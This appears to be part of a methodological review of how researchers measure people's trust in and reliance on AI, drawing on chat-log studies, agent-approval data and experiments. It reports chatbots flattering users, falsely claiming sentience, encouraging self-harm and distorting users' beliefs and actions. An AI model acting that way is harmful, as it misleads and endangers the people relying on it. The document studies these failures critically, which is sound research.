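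The team also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user returning to the conversation to say that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and actual value judgment distortion in none. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot. This is plausible if the model raised few false alarms, but the team had only a handful of confirmed cases to check it against.

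The study also has no comparison group. Someone who sent a regrettable message that Claude had drafted might have written a worse one alone, or a friend might have talked them out of it.

### What a thumbs-up shows

The study's results on approval and on changes over time come from a different set of records. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, but keeps those that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users choose which conversations to rate, and may be more likely to rate those they found unusually helpful or unusually bad. The rates in this set therefore can't be compared directly with those from the random sample.

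About 80% of all ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of potential. It was also higher when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but much lower when they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. This is probably because the signs of a misaligned action include regret, whereas someone persuaded of something false doesn't know it and has no reason to complain.

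A thumbs-up is therefore decent evidence that someone was satisfied when they clicked, but it doesn't reliably show that the conversation served them well. It also doesn't show that they wanted the harmful part. A user might approve of a reply because it was kind and detailed, and would have liked it just as much if it had also questioned their theory about the neighbours. Researchers would have to show people both replies to find out.

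Training models to maximise thumbs-ups might make them more disempowering. The team tested a related possibility using a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This preference model therefore didn't favour such replies, as users who gave thumbs-ups seemed to, but it didn't select against them either.

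In the feedback data, disempowerment potential became more common over time, rising sharply around June 2025. The paper's abstract reports this increase without mentioning that it comes from self-selected ratings. The measured rate can rise even if conversations stay the same. Suppose that users rate 900 coding conversations and 100 personal ones each month, and ten of these, all personal, are worrying. If the models get better at coding and frustrated programmers stop leaving ratings, so that coding ratings fall to 400, the worrying share doubles from 1% to 2%. Rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation. But the people who rate conversations about relationships may have changed too, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The team doesn't claim to know the cause.

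### Whether people come to trust their agents

Records of clicks and settings need less interpretation by a model than conversations do, but analysts still have to decide what they mean. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

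Anthropic says that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's news summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, repeats this interpretation in its headline. But automatic approval is a form of reliance, and reliance can rise even when trust does not. The rise has at least four other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic itself mentions.

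People may have changed what they use the agent for. Someone may let an agent draft a report unsupervised but not repair a payment system. Anthropic's later report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. But running and deploying software also grew, from 14% to 21%, and mistakes there can be expensive. These figures describe all users together, so they can't show whether individuals moved to safer tasks as they gained experience.

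The models also improved. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did the last of them months later, often with a newer model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If users noticed such improvements, their trust may well have grown because the agent had become more trustworthy, rather than because they had spent more time with it. Anthropic could separate these two effects by comparing people who were in their first 50 sessions in October with people who were in theirs in January.

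Another possibility is that people got tired of the prompts. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of every file it writes and every command it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announces a setting with fewer prompts. The software developer Simon Willison comments that "confirmation fatigue is real". Resilient Cyber's newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or people may have approved them without reading. Either could lead someone to turn the prompts off.

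The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users didn't simply stop paying attention. Anthropic takes it as a sign of active monitoring, in which people let the agent work and step in when needed. But some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user on automatic approval can only interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In about 32%, the user supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are also both averages, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt.

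Finally, dissatisfied users may have left, which can change the average even if nobody changes their habits. If half of all users gave up before their 750th session, and none of them had ever used automatic approval, that alone would raise the rate from 20% to 40%. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up date and the report's publication took about five sessions a day, so users who got that far were unusually committed.

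Hicke and Tomlinson's findings make this explanation more plausible. They followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users for up to six months in 2024 and found that the heaviest users differed from the others from early on, for instance by writing more complex messages and using the chatbot more for professional work. Individuals changed little, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Bing Copilot is a chatbot with no comparable approval setting, so this doesn't prove that Claude Code's users changed as little. But it shows that a difference between newcomers and veterans can look like learning when it is mostly a difference between people.

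Growing trust probably explains some of the rise, but the published figures can't show how much. The most important alternative to test seems to be that dissatisfied users left, which Anthropic could check by comparing the same people's early and late sessions. Asking some of them why they changed the setting would help separate trust from fatigue.

### Who holds the records

Outsiders can't run these tests because only Anthropic has the data. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells Claude Code and its report advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. The report says this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That advice doesn't depend much on the trust explanation, since compulsory approval would also do little good if tired users approved everything. The advice would have less support if the rise came mainly from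 cautious users leaving.

A commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong, and Anthropic also published the unflattering finding that users approve of conversations that might mislead them. Two of that paper's four authors work outside the company. But a company decides which questions to study and which results to publish, and readers can't see the studies it doesn't release. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says of companies' usage reports that "we have reason to doubt what they disclose".

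Privacy makes the problem harder because the conversations contain medical worries, family quarrels and business secrets that nobody should simply publish. It also limits the company's own checks. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its public API, but they couldn't read the underlying sessions to see where the model had gone wrong. In the cases they could check by hand, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower.

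Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and definitions, so anyone can apply the same method to other conversations. The largest public source is WildChat, which has over 4.7 million conversations from people who agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed WildChat and released all of its data and code, so critics can rerun the analysis and check individual labels, which they can't do with Anthropic's studies. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) argues that without such datasets the information would be "locked inside for-profit companies".

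But WildChat is a poor substitute for a company's records. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even its occasional users resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users, and that much of its later traffic consisted of near-identical prompts, apparently from automated programs. Its users also knew that others would read what they wrote. If a researcher applied Sharma's method to WildChat and got twice Anthropic's rate, the difference could come from the people, the models or the setting. To check Anthropic's figure, an outsider would need access to Anthropic's conversations, perhaps under an arrangement like METR's review of the company's internal data.

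### Histories that users donate

Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat records, since ChatGPT lets people download their own conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations this way from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Donated histories can cover years of one person's use, and donors wrote most of their messages without knowing that a researcher would read them.

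Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gathered the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, containing about 138,000 conversations, for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Over time, these people asked about a wider range of subjects and disclosed more kinds of personal information, which the paper describes as an expansion of trust and reliance. This interpretation has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because someone who needs an answer and can't get an appointment may describe a rash without much trust in the reply. The study also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and soon given up.

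Some of the labels are also doubtful. The study counted a message as potentially treating ChatGPT like a person if it contained "you" or "please", among other signs. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Much of that increase could have come from longer conversations or from ChatGPT making more suggestions, rather than from growing deference, because one accepted suggestion was enough for a conversation to count.

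People who donate their records differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, the 237 donors tended to be single, to have used chatbots for longer and to disclose more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers used a Heckman selection model to adjust their results for how likely each participant was to donate. This adjustment depends on assumptions about why people donate, which the researchers can't fully check without the missing records.

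*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people chosen because they had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. All of their conversations showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers wrote 28 definitions, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a model apply them to every message. Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

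Unlike the Anthropic team, Moore and colleagues could read the conversations. They checked 560 labels by hand and found that the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. They also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. More than a third of the violence flags were false, even though the team had set a stricter threshold for such sensitive labels. The model and definitions differed from those in Sharma's study, but the results show that labelling can be reasonably accurate overall and still go wrong on rare events. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions based on AI labelling.

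Moore and colleagues can't estimate how common such cases are, because they recruited people who had already been harmed. They also can't show that flattery caused the delusions, because they had no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who weren't harmed. Sharma and colleagues could estimate how often Claude validated delusional beliefs in a week of ordinary use, but they saw each conversation in isolation and seldom learned what happened next. Moore and colleagues could follow a person through hundreds of conversations, and for some participants journalists had confirmed the events outside the chat. To connect the two studies, researchers would need to know how many people with conversations like those in Sharma's sample are later harmed in the way Moore's participants were. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent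 researchers, which would be a start.

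## How participants, tasks and wording change the findings

Two studies of the same question can disagree because their participants, tasks or wording differ. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of a study and keeping the rest the same. Some have tested research methods this way, by giving people a different task, describing the same system in different words, or replacing the people with a simulation.

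### Predicting an AI's answer or using it

Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. They commonly ask people to predict what an AI will decide. If an explanation helps people predict well, the researchers assume it will also help people who use the AI's advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this assumption with photographs of meals.

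For each meal, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 75% of the answers right and explained them with either four example meals it identified as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own answer. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

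| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more when it gave examples | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A study that used only the prediction task would have concluded that people trust and prefer examples, and that both explanations work equally well. In the decision task, most people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with examples. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients). If a designer had given users the explanation they liked best in the decision task, they would therefore have missed more of the AI's mistakes.

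Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from effort. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it and follow the advice. This is plausible, but the two experiments also had separate participants, paid them different amounts ($2 and $5), and showed the correct fat content only in the prediction task. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance, but the repeats kept these differences in design.

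In a third study, 11 people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more carefully, as the prediction task had. If so, researchers who ask people to think aloud may see more careful use of AI than they would otherwise. The evidence is thin, because if all 11 had chosen by tossing a coin, eight or more would have picked the examples about 11% of the time.

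### What researchers call the system

In many studies, participants know little about a system except what the researchers call it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people, mostly in the UK, one of ten terms for a system. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", harder to control than a "computer program", and more human-like than most of the others. But the term had no detectable effect on whether they thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays. The researchers suggest that once people compare a system with a human, they may treat every term as meaning "not a human".

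The team then repeated part of a well-known study with 622 new participants. In the original, people trusted an "algorithm" less than a human manager to evaluate call-centre workers, but about as much to assign maintenance jobs in a factory. Langer's team used the same scenarios with six terms for the system. People trusted the system less than the manager to evaluate workers, whatever the system was called. They trusted it significantly less to assign jobs under four of the terms, including "artificial intelligence", but not when it was called a "computer program" or a "robot". Langer and colleagues conclude that their study could have supported or contradicted the original depending on which term they used.

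That conclusion is tentative because only about 45 people saw each term in the job-assignment scenario, and a result could easily be significant for one term but not for another by chance. Wording also can't be the only reason the studies differ, since the original study's own term, "algorithm", was among the four for which its result did not replicate.

Comparing the terms with each other gives better evidence. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Because of how the paper coded its regression, these are differences in the worker-evaluation scenario, although the paper presents them as overall differences. The "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted for evaluating workers but the least trusted for assigning jobs. The terms had no detectable effect on a seven-question measure of whether the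 procedure was just, perhaps because small effects on single questions averaged out.

These experiments took place before ChatGPT was released. "AI" may now make people think of a chatbot they use every day, so the ranking of the terms could well have changed.

### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI can have a placebo effect, in which people feel a benefit because they expect one. They told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, for instance by watching them through a webcam, but no AI was used. In an experiment with 369 people, those who believed in the AI expected to do better but did not make significantly fewer errors. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed AI.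 They rated their own performance higher with it, but their error rate again did not change significantly.

A researcher who only asked those 100 people whether the AI had helped would have reported a benefit. The developers in METR's first trial used real AI, and they also wrongly believed it had saved them time.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, warned 33 of their 64 participants that an AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but these participants still expected to do better with it. A further online study of 95 people found the same optimism. Perhaps participants doubted that researchers would test a harmful system. They also did slightly better at identifying briefly flashed letters when they thought the AI was on, and a statistical model of their responses suggested that they gathered information faster. This differs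 from the result with word puzzles, so belief in an AI may affect performance on some tasks and not on others.

A more recent study used an ordinary computer mouse. For von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 students clicked on targets with the mouse as it was, with supposed "predictive AI", and with supposed AI that read signals from their body. The researchers measured performance using Fitts' law, which relates the time people take to reach a target to its distance and width. In its simplest form:

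Throughput = log₂(2D / W) / T

where D is the distance, W is the width and T is the time taken. A target 8 cm away and 1 cm wide has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second.

Participants' expectations averaged 3.61 out of 7 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each AI version. Their throughput hardly differed, at 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, 5.57 with predictive AI and 5.60 with the body sensor. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. Usability scores were 83 out of 100 for the plain mouse and for predictive AI, but 73 for the body sensor. That drop was significant in one statistical test but not in another that made fewer assumptions. The label may not have caused the drop, since participants had to keep their other hand on a fake sensor.

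The interview findings differed from the ratings and the click data. Participants described the mouse labelled as having predictive AI as smoother and faster, and nobody suspected a deception, although several wondered whether they had simply had more practice. If von Felten and colleagues had used only interviews, they would probably have concluded that the label improved the experience. However, with 28 participants, a small effect on the ratings could have gone undetected.

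Most studies that compare people with and without AI can't separate what the AI does from what people expect of it. Kosch and colleagues recommend adding a group that uses a sham AI, like the placebo group in a drug trial. This works for software that makes adjustments users can't see, but users would notice if a chatbot did nothing. Researchers can instead give every group the same chatbot and describe it differently to each.

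### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six LLMs, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Participants first read a page with the model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5, and the rest read about a weaker one. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

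Before using a model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if they had read a description of a stronger model, compared with 4.79 if they had read about a weaker one. The gap was smaller after the three tasks, but it remained. People who read the inflated descriptions gave higher ratings even though they were using worse models on average, since the strongest model in a family can't be described as a stronger one, nor the weakest as a weaker one.

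The description did not detectably affect the quality of people's work, while better models did improve it. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, which was also how well the human raters agreed with each other. With such a noisy measure, the study could have missed a small effect of the description. This noise also weakens the study's finding that people's opinions of the model changed depending on whether it met their expectations, not on how well they had done.

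When working on the acronyms, people who had read the inflated description also sent more and shorter messages and submitted answers closer to the model's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but the averages they compare combine the effects of the description and the model's real ability. People with a weak model may need more attempts whatever they have read. Comparing people who used the same model under different descriptions would separate the two effects.

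The questionnaires covered usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, so the study doesn't directly show that descriptions change trust. It does give researchers a reason to be careful with names. Vereschak and colleagues include the importance of first impressions in their guidelines for trust experiments, and participants form an impression from a famous name before the first message. Hiding the name, as the *PRISM-X* team did, makes sense in a study of which model people find better to work with. In a study of how far customers will trust a product, hiding the name would be less realistic because customers also respond to the product's reputation.

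### Where participants come from

Most of the people in these experiments live in a few rich countries. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) measured how common this is at CHI, the field's largest conference. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, psychologists' term for the people they usually study. Of the 3,269 papers published at CHI from 2016 to 2020, 2,768 reported a study with people. Among the samples whose country was known, 73% were Western, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. India and China each supplied about a fifth as many samples as their populations would warrant, and 102 countries supplied none.

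The researchers could determine the participants' country for only 39% of the papers. They consider the 73% Western share conservative, because authors rarely state the country when readers can assume it is the US. The Western share fell from 84% in 2016 to 70% in 2020. Convenience explains part of the pattern, as 81% of the papers studied people from a country where at least one author worked.

Research in neighbouring fields also focuses mostly on Western countries. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found that 75% of human-robot interaction studies with a known location took place in Western countries. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) reports that 84% of studies from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, focused on Western populations. All these counts cover research done mostly before chatbots became common.

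Researchers can study only Americans if they limit their conclusions to Americans, so Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, compared samples with conclusions in 206 user studies of AI explanations. Most of the studies sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general.

Peters and Carman also give a reason to expect this to matter. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain people's behavior by their beliefs and character, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China gave more weight to roles, norms and circumstances. If asked why a nurse is helping a patient, some people would mention her kindness and others her job. AI explanations usually follow the first pattern, describing a system's behavior in terms of beliefs or character. For example, one learning program told students that it "thinks your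 current level matches" an exercise, when it could have said that the exercise had suited most other students at that level.

Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of AI explanation. So far, the finding that explanations increase over-reliance is well supported only for the people studied, who were largely Western crowd workers and students. It may also hold in other cultures, but a larger American sample would not show whether it does.

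### Answers that a chatbot may have written

Recruiting online makes it easier to reach people in other countries, but researchers then have to confirm that a person gave the answers. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of 200 people, partly by asking questions that a current chatbot would answer correctly, such as what colour the sky is.

Morabito and colleagues used stricter checks. They put a button on each page that browser software could detect but people could not see, and hid keywords in the page's code that would appear in a program's messages if it had read the code. They also looked for signs of automation in the browser and read every submission. They removed and replaced ten participants. That number covers careless participants as well as automated ones, so it is not an estimate of how many used AI. These checks are better at catching software that completes a study by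 itself than at catching a person who asks a chatbot in another window and types in the reply.

Hidden chatbot use by participants is especially damaging in research on reliance. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, is supposed to show what they would do alone. If that answer came from a chatbot, the experimenter is measuring how often one AI's answer is replaced by another's. Answers to a trust questionnaire may also come from a chatbot instead of reflecting the participant's own trust.

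### Simulated participants

Some researchers use LLMs in place of participants on purpose, because simulated participants are cheap and always available. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether simulated participants respond to AI advice as people do. It used a 2025 experiment called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the agent sounded certain, fairly sure or unsure.

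Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several open models and calculated how likely each was to choose to rely on the agent. The table shows two of the five subjects and two of the models.

| Agent's wording | Subject | People who relied | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | College mathematics | 90.1% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Certain | Law | 83.3% | 1.8% | 33.4% |
| Fairly sure | College mathematics | 58.5% | 48.8% | 35.0% |
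| Fairly sure | Law | 49.6% | 0.3% | 23.7% |
| Unsure | College mathematics | 14.6% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Unsure | Law | 7.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The models reproduced the main pattern, that people rely more on an agent that sounds certain. Across all 15 combinations of wording and subject, Qwen 72B's rates were in nearly the same order as people's, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But a rule that ignored the subject and used only people's average for each kind of wording would have scored higher, at 0.94.

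Of the models tested this way, Mistral Small came closest, but its rates were still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. In a separate test where models gave a one-word decision, the smallest model looked up every answer, while another relied on the agent at least 66% of the time, even when the agent sounded unsure.

The models also poorly predicted how much reliance differs between subject areas. Mistral Small's estimates of the difference between two subject areas were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5. Small changes in presentation also affected the models' answers. Swapping which of two letters stood for "rely" changed a model's rates by 4 to 8 points on average.

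Giving the models personalities did not reliably help. When Wang and Hu gave them descriptions of users with different habits, such as checking answers or often using chatbots, one model's reliance rates moved closer to people's, but the differences it showed between subjects became less accurate.

The test compares the models with only 50 people in one experiment, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and they tested none of the leading commercial models, which might do better. Still, the result resembles that of *PRISM-X*, where GPT-4o ranked models much as people did overall but predicted individuals poorly. Wang and Hu also cite two other 2026 studies, in which simulated users misjudged how often people succeed at tasks and exaggerated the differences between social groups.

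On Lee and See's definition, trust requires a person who could be harmed. A simulated user cannot be harmed, so even an accurate simulation would not involve trust. At best, it could predict what people would do.

### One question, six designs

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors trust an AI assistant too much can't find out from a single trust score. Benk and colleagues point out that even equal scores for trust in a self-driving car are hard to compare when one failure causes a delay and another causes a death. Each of the main study designs answers part of the hospital's question and needs a different comparison.

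| Design | What researchers observe | Comparison needed | Conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | Each doctor's ratings of statements such as "I can depend on this assistant" | The same doctors' ratings of versions known to be more and less accurate | That doctors who give high ratings follow wrong advice |
| Advice experiment | How often doctors accept right and wrong advice | Known correct answers, and each doctor's answer before seeing the advice | How often doctors accept wrong advice in the clinic, where errors may be rarer and the stakes are higher |
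| Interview | The occasions doctors describe and the reasons they give | Observation or records of the same occasions, and interviews with doctors who stopped using the assistant | What share of all the doctors trust it too much |
| Opinion survey | The share of doctors who say they trust the assistant or check its output | The assistant's measured accuracy on the tasks the doctors had in mind | That doctors check its output as often as they say |
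| Field trial | Diagnostic errors and patients' health over weeks or months | A randomly assigned group without the assistant, or with a version designed to encourage checking | That too much trust caused any harm, unless the trial also tracked how doctors used the advice |
| Usage records | How often doctors accept, edit or override the output | An independent check of which outputs were wrong, and the same doctors' earlier records | That doctors accepted wrong output because they trusted it, and not because they were tired or following a rule |
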